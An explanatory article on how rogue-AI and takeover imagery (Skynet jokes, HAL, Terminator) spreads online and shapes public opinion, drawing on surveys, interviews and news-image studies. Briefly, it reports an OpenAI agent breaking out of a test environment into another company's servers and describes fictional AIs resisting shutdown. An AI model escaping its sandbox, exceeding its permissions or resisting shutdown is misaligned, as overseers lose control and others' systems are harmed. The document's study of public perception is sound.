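# Rogue AI in online culture: how fears of AI takeover spread, and what they do to public opinion

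## What rogue AI imagery is and how researchers study it

Rogue AI imagery consists of the pictures, plots, names and catchphrases that people use to talk about machines escaping human control. Most of it comes from films, but much of it now appears in conversations unrelated to films. On 24 February 2016, the robotics company Boston Dynamics published a video of its humanoid robot Atlas, in which a man with a hockey stick torments the robot until it ends up on the ground. The same day, *So that's how Skynet got started* (adamg, 2016) shared the video with readers of Universal Hub, a Boston news site, without explaining the joke in its headline.

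To get the joke, a reader must know that Skynet is the human-built military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The reader must also play along with the idea that a robot could hold a grudge, and see that adamg is not making a prediction. One commenter underneath found the robot creepy "even though it's kind of cool". Digital Trends' *The latest Boston Dynamics video has inspired tons of ‘Robot Lives Matter’* recorded that within days Skynet had become the running internet joke about Atlas.

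### The terms

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of worst-case scenarios, defines rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against human interests. A slightly stricter definition is more useful for sorting what people post: a system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists correction. Headline writers use the term more loosely. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools) broke out of a test environment and into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and many headlines called it rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward rejected the word because the agent was pursuing the task it had been given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended,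 but not in the sense of a machine with malicious goals of its own, which is the kind films nearly always show.

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain control over human society against human wishes. It need not involve robots or shooting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a group of AI researchers who describe the danger in terms of both the survival of the species and "permanent disempowerment". A takeover that people reversed after a year would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Present-day harms are those AI is already causing or is about to cause,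 such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

Three more terms describe how the imagery spreads. A trope is a plot or figure that recurs across many stories and that audiences recognise without explanation, such as the machine that refuses to be switched off. A meme is a picture, phrase or joke format that people copy, alter and pass on online. One member of Apolitical, a network for public servants, described putting a meme in a daily work email. It showed a cheerful robot, with a caption saying that the robot was sparing someone in the uprising because they had thanked ChatGPT. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects and suggests how to judge it. "Skynet wakes up" and "company fails to secure its test servers" could both describe the Hugging Face breach, but the first blames the machine and the second blames the company.

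### From *R.U.R.* to "Skynet Day"

The rogue AI trope is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) explored the idea of thinking machines, and the Czech writer Karel Čapek supplied the plot in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a company manufactures artificial workers, the workers rebel, and humanity dies out. The play gave English the word "robot" and had been translated into thirty languages by 1923.

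In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the threat is a single computer with a calm voice rather than a rebel army. HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship, reads the lips of two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it and sets out to kill them. James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel put a machine called Skynet in charge of nuclear weapons. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) recounts how Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence from humans and learns "at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August and attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won and keep humans inside a simulation.

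Fiction also has plenty of friendly machines, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, so the takeover trope reflects a choice among the available portrayals. It also differs from what most researchers who worry about AI have in mind. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), an essay on the hypothesis that machine intelligence will one day far exceed human intelligence, criticizes popular culture for equating the hypothesis with a robot uprising led by malevolent AI. It points out that serious versions of the argument stress an *indifferent* AI that does damage while pursuing some other goal.

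By the 2010s people could use the trope outside film. When IBM's computer Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, one of the losers, Ken Jennings, wrote on his answer screen "I for one welcome our new computer overlords", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale* (2011). Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* traces the line to a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons* in which a newsreader wrongly believes that giant space ants are conquering the Earth. A snowclone is a stock phrase with a slot to fill, and Jennings filled this one with "computer".

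Officials also adopted the shorthand. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" when discussing weapons that could kill without a human decision. Reynolds (2023) objects in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that such talk can hide the more routine ways armies already use AI, such as sorting data and suggesting targets. After the Hugging Face breach, Kellman and Bahr, writing for the Associated Press, called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July 2026, but they gave no figures for how many people use it.

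### Recognising, imagining, expecting, worrying, acting

Writers on the subject often treat wide familiarity with Skynet as evidence that people widely fear AI. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a textbook chapter on *Terminator 2*, Curtin argues that the film has fed public fear. The evidence cited includes a YouTube user's comment comparing Israeli drone footage to a scene from *The Terminator*. The comment shows that the user knew the film and found the likeness striking, but it was also about a real weapon in a real war, and Curtin offers no measurement of anyone's fear.

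At least five things are in play here, and a researcher needs a separate question for each. Take an invented respondent, Denise, a bus driver of 46:

| | A question that would measure it | Denise's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the image | What is Skynet? | "The computer in *Terminator*. The second one's better." |
| Imagining the scenario | How might AI take over? | Talks for two minutes: power stations, phones, then drones |
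| Expecting it | How likely is that in the next fifty years? | "One in a hundred, if that" |
| Worrying about it | How worried are you, from 0 to 10? | 1 |
| Acting on the worry | What have you done about it this year? | Nothing |

Denise types "Skynet" under every robot video her brother sends her. She scores as high as anyone on the first two rows and close to zero on the rest. A researcher who saw only her comments would probably classify her as alarmed.

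People don't have to move through the rows in order, either. Someone who has never seen the films can worry a good deal after reading a newspaper. How much people worry about a takeover also depends on the stakes, not just on whether they expect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity, and notes that experts disagree about both. Someone can therefore be very worried about a 2% chance of takeover, or unworried despite being certain it will happen in a thousand years, without being confused. A worried person may also do nothing because they can't think of anything useful to do.

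### What the methods can and cannot show

Content analysis means collecting posts or articles and coding them by fixed rules, by hand or with software. It appeals to researchers because the material is abundant and people wrote it for one another, not in response to a researcher's questions. In *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026) gathered 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people mistreating robots, including the 2016 Atlas video. They used six software tools to label each comment positive, neutral or negative. Three were older tools (a scored word list and two models trained on tweets), and three were general-purpose large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

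Among the comments on humanoid robots that the three older tools all labeled neutral, "Skynet" appeared 365 times. The most frequent phrase in the comments they all labeled positive was the overlords joke. The large language models tended to label science-fiction references negative. Tolj and colleagues think this is probably because they had instructed the models to treat talk of robots remembering the abuse and taking revenge as negative. The same joke can therefore count as neutral or negative depending on the coding rule. The negative category also included pity, so a negative label did not necessarily mean fear of robots. "Poor robot" appeared 379 times in the comments on humanoids that the older tools labeled negative.

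All six tools agreed on only 26.5% of the comments. Keeping only those comments made the labels more reliable, but it removed every science-fiction reference from the negative ones. People also found the labelling difficult. Two readers who labelled 900 comments separately agreed on about 76% of them, and the comments they disagreed on were often sarcastic or full of pop culture.

This is one reason why a count of posts is not a measure of fear. Another is plain arithmetic. The number of Skynet comments under a video is

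views × comments per view × share of comments that mention Skynet.

When Tolj and colleagues collected their data, the Atlas video had about 40.7 million views and 47,104 comments, or roughly one comment for every 865 views. Comments can increase without any increase in fear if YouTube recommends the video more widely, an argument breaks out below it, or the joke comes into fashion. Later commenters also copy the tone of early ones. Fear can also grow among people who never post. Counting posts is a sensible way to track how a story spreads, which matters to the theory of social amplification of risk (the idea that people and media who pass on news of a danger strengthen or weaken public concern about it), but measuring the concern itself requires another method.

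A *Terminator* joke about a robot can also raise a reasonable question about who is buying it, and counting words won't separate the two. Researchers writing in The Conversation studied 88,970 tweets from 2007 to 2020 about Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and found dark humour and *Terminator* references mixed with suspicion about the robot's purpose. The company's chief executive dismissed the negative reactions as "fiction". The researchers disagreed, pointing out that military money had helped develop the technology and that the company's founder expected military customers.

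Interviews are better at establishing what a person meant, because the interviewer can ask. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets, then explored those topics in 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They treat frames as shared schemas that people use to interpret the world and act in it, and they found frames competing in debates over how AI gets made, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. Software alone could have found the topics, but the interviews were needed to see how people used them, for instance when deciding who was to blame for a harm.

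Both halves of the study have limits, most of which Anthis and colleagues acknowledge. The main Twitter sample covers only Verified accounts and ends in April 2023, shortly before Twitter closed the channel researchers had used to collect posts. The interviewees came from the attendance lists of LinkedIn events; 77% were men and half lived in the United States. Interviews like these can reveal kinds of reasoning but cannot measure how common each kind is among the public. The interviewer's prompts also matter, though film references came up readily in a study quoted in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), where the prompt was just the term "AI".

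Researchers need an opinion poll with a representative sample to estimate what share of the public recognizes rogue AI imagery or worries about AI. Recognition is easier to measure than worry. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. But when a survey asks only whether people worry about AI, respondents may have different worries in mind. Most people worry about things like losing a job rather than existential risk, according to research reviewed in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024).

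Fixed answers can also make it impossible to tell fear from joking. In December 2024 the publisher Future asked 1,028 people in the United States and Britain whether they were polite to AI, and why. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported that 12% of AI users were polite in case of a robot uprising, and interpreted this as fear. AI users made up about half the sample, so the 12% represents some 30 people in each country. The article reported only two reasons for politeness, that it is the right thing to do and that there might be an uprising. Someone who chose the second may have been frightened or joking.

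Polls also make it hard to identify causes. If people who have seen *The Terminator* turned out to worry more about AI, the film might have worried them, or people who already worry about AI might like that sort of film. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents different texts or images. Suppose 1,000 people see a red-eyed Terminator and their worry averages 5.4 on a ten-point scale, while another 1,000 see a server room and average 5.1. Because the images were assigned at random, the 0.3-point difference is the effect of the picture, give or take sampling error.

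Experiments in this area are artificial. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers prepared a "doomsday packet" of two articles, one on catastrophic AI risks and one on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, with comprehension questions on each. Reading articles and answering questions about them is very different from scrolling past a meme. Almost everyone in the control group has also seen rogue AI imagery before, so random assignment can isolate how much one more Terminator image adds to a person's worry, but not the effect of the previous forty years of such images.

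## How science fiction supplies the pictures people use

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, to describe the future, and noted which films came up. This is one way to find out what decades of films have left in people's minds. They interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They wanted people with no expert knowledge of AI, so they excluded anyone who studied a scientific or technical subject or worked in IT. They did not seek out science fiction fans, and only 15 of the 60 said they liked the genre.

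The students first said what AI and robots brought to mind. They then described a very bad future and a very good one, whether or not they thought either was likely. A separate part of the interview covered what they expected to happen, so the design separates imagining a takeover from expecting one.

### The imagination gap

The students easily imagined bad futures. One described a world in flames, with people fighting robots and survivors living in small groups, and added that it probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Another answered the question with "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used titles as shorthand like this and left the interviewer to fill in the plot. For many, the first image was from *The Terminator*. One student worried about a nonviolent future in which people sit at home with nothing useful to do, as in *WALL-E*.

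Students described good futures in much less detail. One student's consisted of better healthcare, better education and more security in every country. Others mentioned smart homes and machines that would cook and wash the dishes. By far the most common theme was an easier life. Only a few students named films with a hopeful picture of AI, and they chose *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. These are odd choices, because in *Elysium* the rich live on a space station above a ruined Earth, and *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) lists *Her* beside *The Terminator* as an example of American dystopia. Some students based their good future on the early scenes of a film, before anything goes wrong.

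Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap": people can describe bad futures with AI vividly and in detail, but good ones only briefly and vaguely. The students had plenty of hopes, so Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of ready-made stories about good futures. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some of those who found the good one easier said it was the future they wanted, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect wishful thinking.

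The interviews cannot show that science fiction causes the gap, because all the students live in a culture full of the same films and there is no comparison group. One student suggested instead that a bad future has more potential for drama than one in which everyone is satisfied. If that's right, people asked to invent a future on the spot might reach for conflict whatever they had watched, just as screenwriters do. But Vicsek and Pinter's account has some support, because students who managed a detailed good future had usually drawn on news about AI, conversations with friends and family, or their own use of AI.

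Science fiction came up unprompted in 50 of the 60 interviews. Eight students said it had not influenced them at all, but seven of those eight had also mentioned it unprompted. The other students did so at about the same rate (43 of 52), though eight people are too few for a reliable comparison. Asking people whether science fiction has influenced them therefore seems a poor way to find out who draws on it.

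Someone who says "like the Matrix" may only want the interviewer to understand quickly, so the 50 should not be read as a count of people whose opinions films had changed. The interviewers had also come close to asking for a film plot, since they asked for a very negative future involving robots.

Some of the students who used these plots had never seen the films. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who didn't watch science fiction, had picked up the idea of a takeover from other people and internet jokes. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that tropes like these now circulate independently of the films. If so, many of the 19% in the CBS News survey who had seen none of the films must know the story anyway.

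### What the students expected

Although the students knew the plot, only two of the 60 thought science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. The typical view was that films contain a little truth, "terribly amplified", as one student put it. Many students accepted that something like the films' bad futures might happen, but put it 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing, which means placing a possible danger so far ahead that it calls for no action now. The interviews had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, so these students were putting the danger beyond the period under discussion and beyond their own lifetimes.

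Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research in which people were less motivated by threats that seemed distant, but they did not measure whether their own students did less about AI as a result. The term also suggests that students are avoiding worry, but a student who says "150 years" may just think the technology has a long way to go.

A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so negative that they became more positive about AI themselves, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The evidence is a handful of students' accounts of their own thinking, but it is a reason not to assume that frightening films can only turn people against AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suspect that people dismiss some real risks because they sound like film plots.

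In the first round of interviews, in 2021–22, several students said they had used only basic assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, and science fiction was often their main material for thinking about the future. By the second round, in 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair automated decisions, and were more likely to say that they relied less on films. The earlier students had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but few still assumed this three years later.

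Using AI did not always weaken the films' influence. Some students thought it had shown them how much the films exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently. Vicsek and Pinter give no counts for either reaction. They also spoke to different students in each round, and between rounds the news about AI had changed along with students' use of it. The shift would be expected if direct experience displaces fiction, but a comparison of two groups of 30 cannot establish that it does.

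Sixty students in one capital city also can't represent Hungarians in general. Vicsek and Pinter point out that young and educated people may fear AI less than others, and have probably encountered more dystopian stories than older people. Almost all the films the students mentioned were American, and nobody mentioned any Hungarian science fiction.

*Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023) reports a representative survey of 1,008 adults in Poland, whom the polling company Ipsos interviewed face to face in May 2023. About 30% said they learned about AI from science fiction films and series, compared with 56% who named the media and 35% who named conversations with friends. Of those who named films and series, 24% had a negative attitude to AI, against 33% of the whole sample. This doesn't show that films make people less negative, because people with more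 education were more likely to name films as a source, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If Poles resemble the Budapest students, many of the other 70% also draw on films without saying so.

### Are news pictures of AI mostly killer robots?

People who don't watch science fiction could also get its imagery from the news. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangers including AI and nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she complained that when the institute began to warn about AI, every article on its work "had a Terminator in it". The institute has since tried to help people imagine better futures by sponsoring contests for stories and television scripts in which AI turns out well.

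Part of the trouble may be the images available to picture editors. Dihal and Duarte (2023) based *Better Images of AI*, a guide to illustrating the subject, on roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, research and the arts. The clichés they advise against include white robots, glowing brains, the falling green code of *The Matrix* and robot versions of the touching hands in Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. They ask illustrators to show what a system can really do, show the people who make and use it, specify the kind of AI, and leave AI out of images for stories about something else. A picture of medical AI, for instance, should not be a humanoid robot with a stethoscope. The project behind the guide has offered a free library of alternative images since December 2021.

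The imagination gap also appeared in a participant who knows the field. This researcher from Nigeria had tried to picture an illustration for a report on African women in AI but "couldn't think of anything beyond brains and neurons and blue."

Dihal and Duarte argue that robot pictures hide the people responsible for AI systems, and that androids with guns spread fear and misrepresent what autonomous weapons look like. Testing the claim about fear would require experiments with such images. They also object to pictures of brains, partly because AI systems are "highly specialised", but that no longer describes the leading models. Their guide to stock images can show which pictures are on sale, but not how often newspapers buy them.

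Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025), in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, studied the pictures German newspapers printed with articles about AI. They took six quality titles, from the left-wing *taz* to the conservative *Die Welt*, and collected the illustrated print articles with "artificial intelligence" or its German abbreviation in the headline or subtitle. The articles came from 2019 and from the year beginning in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Three coders recorded what was in each of the 818 images. One image could contain several things, so the percentages for people, computers and robots are shares of everything pictured.

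| Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues' count | 2019 | Nov 2022 – Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Objects pictured | 219 | 1,009 |
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Share of the robots that were humanoid | 80% | 97% |
| Images coded as raising risks | 26% | 39% |

Contrary to the common claim, the pictures in these newspapers usually showed a person, typically someone in the story, such as a scientist or a manager. The coders found 67 robots in the later period, so at least about nine in ten images had no robot. Articles about text and image generators rarely had a picture of one. The coders didn't record whether the robots looked threatening, so the number of *killer* robots is unknown, but it can't be higher than the number of robots.

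The number of robots rose even though their percentage fell. In 2019, 16% of 219 objects comes to about 35 robots. Someone who read all six titles would have seen nearly twice as many in the year after ChatGPT's release, among far more pictures of other things. The share of images that raised risks, either in the picture itself or in the caption and headlines around it, went up by half, so the smaller proportion of robots did not mean a more positive view of AI.

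Earlier counts differ. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues' automated analysis found that robots were the most common type of news image of AI and became more common between 2015 and 2019, but did not name all the outlets or explain the coding in detail. Kong found people in 72% of the *New York Times*'s AI images and 85% of *China Daily*'s. When those papers showed an AI application, it was typically a humanoid robot. The complaint about robots is much stronger when applied to how editors depict AI itself than to how they illustrate AI news in general.

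Javorsky's experience may also be compatible with the German figures. She was recalling articles about one organisation's warnings in the years when it first gave them, while the German sample covered everything from medical software to chatbots. Every article about a possible takeover could have carried a picture of the Terminator without changing the total much. A separate count of articles about AI risk would settle the matter, but the German study doesn't provide one.

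A study of quality newspapers also leaves out most of the places where people see pictures. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues chose these newspapers partly because politicians, business leaders and other journalists read them. They left out tabloids after a first look turned up few illustrated articles on AI. Those articles might have added little to the total, but they could have looked very different. The study covers only print, so it excludes news websites, video thumbnails and social media, where the Budapest student found her takeover jokes. The search would also have missed an article headlined "Killer robots" if neither the headline nor the subtitle mentioned AI.

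### Is the fear of takeover Western?

The students in Budapest took their bad futures from Hollywood, and a long-standing view holds that the fear itself is Western too. In MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, Joi Ito recalls a Japanese professor who argued in the late 1980s that Japan had integrated robots more successfully because of Shinto. In that tradition, spirits live in everything, including rocks and tools, and humans are not particularly special, so a machine with a spirit is no cause for alarm. *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire* describes a related hypothesis, that Western cultures treat the act of creation as taboo. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) argues from popular culture, contrasting the *Terminator* films with Mighty Atom, the lovable robot boy of Japanese comics known in English as Astro Boy.

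In *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, Frimpong (2024) synthesised 150 studies and listed existential risk among the concerns of Western countries, but described people in Japan as seeing AI as an extension of human labour rather than a threat. Frimpong could use only English-language sources, and the review contains no new survey data.

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov survey of about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023. The paper describes four kinds of story about AI and war, including one in which a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators and another in which AI provides smarter weapons for attack and defense. Most respondents in each country were familiar with the stories, and people in all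 four countries connected the uprising with English-language films such as *The Terminator*.

Japan stood out more for how little the stories had influenced people than for how familiar they were. When Bode and colleagues asked which story had most influenced respondents' thinking, the one about smarter weapons came first in every country. The uprising story came second in France, India and the United States but had little influence in Japan, where 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with only 9% in India. This is the survey's best evidence for the "Western myth" view, but it depends on people knowing what has influenced them, and seven of the eight Budapest students who denied any influence from science fiction had brought up science fiction themselves.

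The Indian responses are a problem for that view. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly Indian films such as *Robot*, its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One*. These films have uprising plots of their own, so Indian audiences can get the story from their own cinema, whoever told it first. The survey also gives a reason to doubt the Terminator's influence on Western audiences. When answering in their own words, many respondents, especially Americans, worried about the wrong people using AI weapons or about the weapons malfunctioning. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator may be less influential than many assume. Their questions were all about weapons, so the answers may not apply to AI in general.

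General worry about AI roughly follows the expected geographic pattern. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, but finds high levels of worry in Western countries. A survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, found the most negative views of AI's effect on society in the United States and Canada, and the most positive in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, but GZERO does not break this result down by country.

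The Western countries in that survey are also rich, and worries about AI replacing office and entry-level workers are especially acute there. People can be pessimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to a robot uprising. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) surveyed another 37-country sample and found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

Japan is a useful test of the two explanations because it is rich but not Western, and it doesn't fit the Astro Boy theory. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) examines an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in which Japanese respondents were strikingly pessimistic about AI, with views closer to those in several Western countries than to those in the rest of Asia. Its proposed explanations don't include fiction, but rather a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business,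 and little experience of using AI.

Some of that pessimism may come from how people answer surveys. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which uses data from 2025, Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement across eight statements about AI. Those statements cover nervousness as well as excitement, so low agreement can't simply mean pessimism. Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that East Asian respondents tend to avoid extreme answers, which would also help explain why so many of their Japanese respondents chose "unsure".

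MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho compared attitudes to robots among university staff in Japan and the United States, using direct questions and implicit measures, which try to detect associations that people don't state. On the implicit measures, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. According to *Global AI Ethics*, most Japanese families are reluctant to have robots care for elderly relatives, despite efforts to introduce them.

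*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robot surgery. The Philippines, not a Western country, was the most concerned of the 29 countries studied, ranking highest for concern on both of those questions and on job losses. None of the questions was about takeover, so the study doesn't show where that fear is strongest. It does suggest caution about explaining attitudes to AI by national culture, because differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in answers. On average, two people from the same country disagreed almost as much as two people picked from anywhere in the survey.

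## How warnings of AI takeover spread on social media

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. In seven posts, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported more than 110 million views the next day, and on 13 September the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million.

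In the passages that Fortune (2026) quoted, Coxon warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that would acquire power and resources. The passages mention no robots or films, but many readers already knew a similar story from films, or from people who had seen them. Coxon added the claim that people who build AI believe a version of that story.

### From signal to secondary effects

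Researchers can use the theory of social amplification of risk to follow a warning of AI takeover as it passes from one group to another. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why some risks that technical experts consider minor cause strong public concern and have large effects on society and the economy. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, gives low-level radiation exposure as an especially clear case. In the proposed explanation, hazards interact with psychological, social, institutional and cultural processes, which can strengthen or weaken the public response.

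The process begins with a signal, which *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception* defines as a message about a hazard that affects how serious or manageable people think the hazard is. A signal can come from an accident, a speech or a screenshot, such as those from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Coxon's signal was a resignation, but the OECD still recorded it in a public log of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

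People and organisations then pass the signal on. Kasperson and colleagues call them amplification stations, and include scientists, news media, cultural groups and personal networks among them. *Media amplification under the floodlight* points out that stations also filter what they circulate, so the message can change. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, was an important early station for Coxon's warning. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to Fortune (2026), and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. His reply added a probability estimate and the authority of a current employee. The writer Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation, because former employees of AI companies had made such claims before.

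After Coxon, a former employee, accused Anthropic of recklessness, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't try to calm people down, as companies normally would. He wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as paddo recounts, though he also published a plan to continue building AI. News organisations carried the warning to people who don't use X, for instance in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

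In the third step, the people who receive the message respond to it. They may worry, ignore it or act on it. Their responses can have secondary effects far removed from the original hazard, such as new laws or a loss of trust in institutions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists several political reactions within about 48 hours. ("Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe.) Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg also counts Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development, but Sanders was already an established critic of the industry, so it would be a mistake to credit Coxon with all of these reactions.

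Earlier warnings had spread much less. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had meanwhile turned against data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. On this account, people angry with AI companies about their power bills had a reason to share an accusation against those companies.

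Lichtenberg also considers what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. True claims can start a cascade as easily as false ones. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he is right, or that he is more credible than Leike or Sharma.

Three resignations are too few to separate these explanations. Coxon's post also came seven weeks after the Hugging Face breach and had Hubinger's endorsement, and X's recommendation system may have promoted it by chance. The theory doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers can use it to decide what to look for but not to predict which warning will spread. A later review, *The social amplification of risk framework*, describes it as a conceptual framework rather than a theory.

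Critics have also asked what grows when a risk is "amplified". An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, uses the phrase "louder or riskier" to distinguish more talk about a danger from an increase in the danger itself. View counts are an imperfect measure of loudness and do not measure the danger. Fortune wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X can count several views from the same person. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* also describes an argument by Wardman and Löfstedt that wider spread on social media does not necessarily mean greater amplification of the risk.

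### Twitter from 2007 to 2018

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the framework to AI using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They looked at when tweets began to significantly associate AI with risk, and at the kinds of risk. They found that AI risk was mostly seen as existential, and that this view became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014.

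No AI disaster explains the timing of the change on Twitter. Automated trading had done damage in the "flash crash" of May 2010 and again in August 2012, when faulty software at the firm Knight Capital flooded the market with orders, but the change came two years later. Neri and Cozman conclude that experts, through their public statements, were "the real movers" of how people perceived the risk.

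The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both warned about AI that year. In the spring, Hawking published an essay with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, arguing that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all. According to the Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, the essay set off arguments about whether robots would enslave us. If so, the discussion had shifted within months from whether people could control AI to a scenario like a film plot.

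Elon Musk made the remark in the Daily Dot's headline in October 2014, while answering an audience question about an hour into a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Emerj reports that the Washington Post and others covered the remark before the video was online, and that many of the articles later had far more views than the video. So most people who knew Musk had called AI a demon had probably never heard the rest of his answer. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* lists symbolic associations among the things that can amplify a risk, and demons have many such associations. In December, Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

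Some of the people presented as experts were not AI specialists, including Musk, who runs companies, and Hawking, who studied black holes. Krakovna (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, complained of the media's relentless focus on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and directed readers to a review of what leading AI researchers thought. Some of those researchers were worried too, but the coverage suggests that fame mattered at least as much as knowledge of AI in determining whose warnings got attention. Hugo Neri's later book *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* argues that fiction also played a role, as images from comics, television and films converged with the public warnings.

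The argument that experts caused the spread rests largely on timing. Neri and Cozman did not do the network analysis needed to trace who passed whose message to whom. Musk's followers might have spread the idea, or journalists might have, or a small community already worried about AI might have been waiting for a celebrity to quote.

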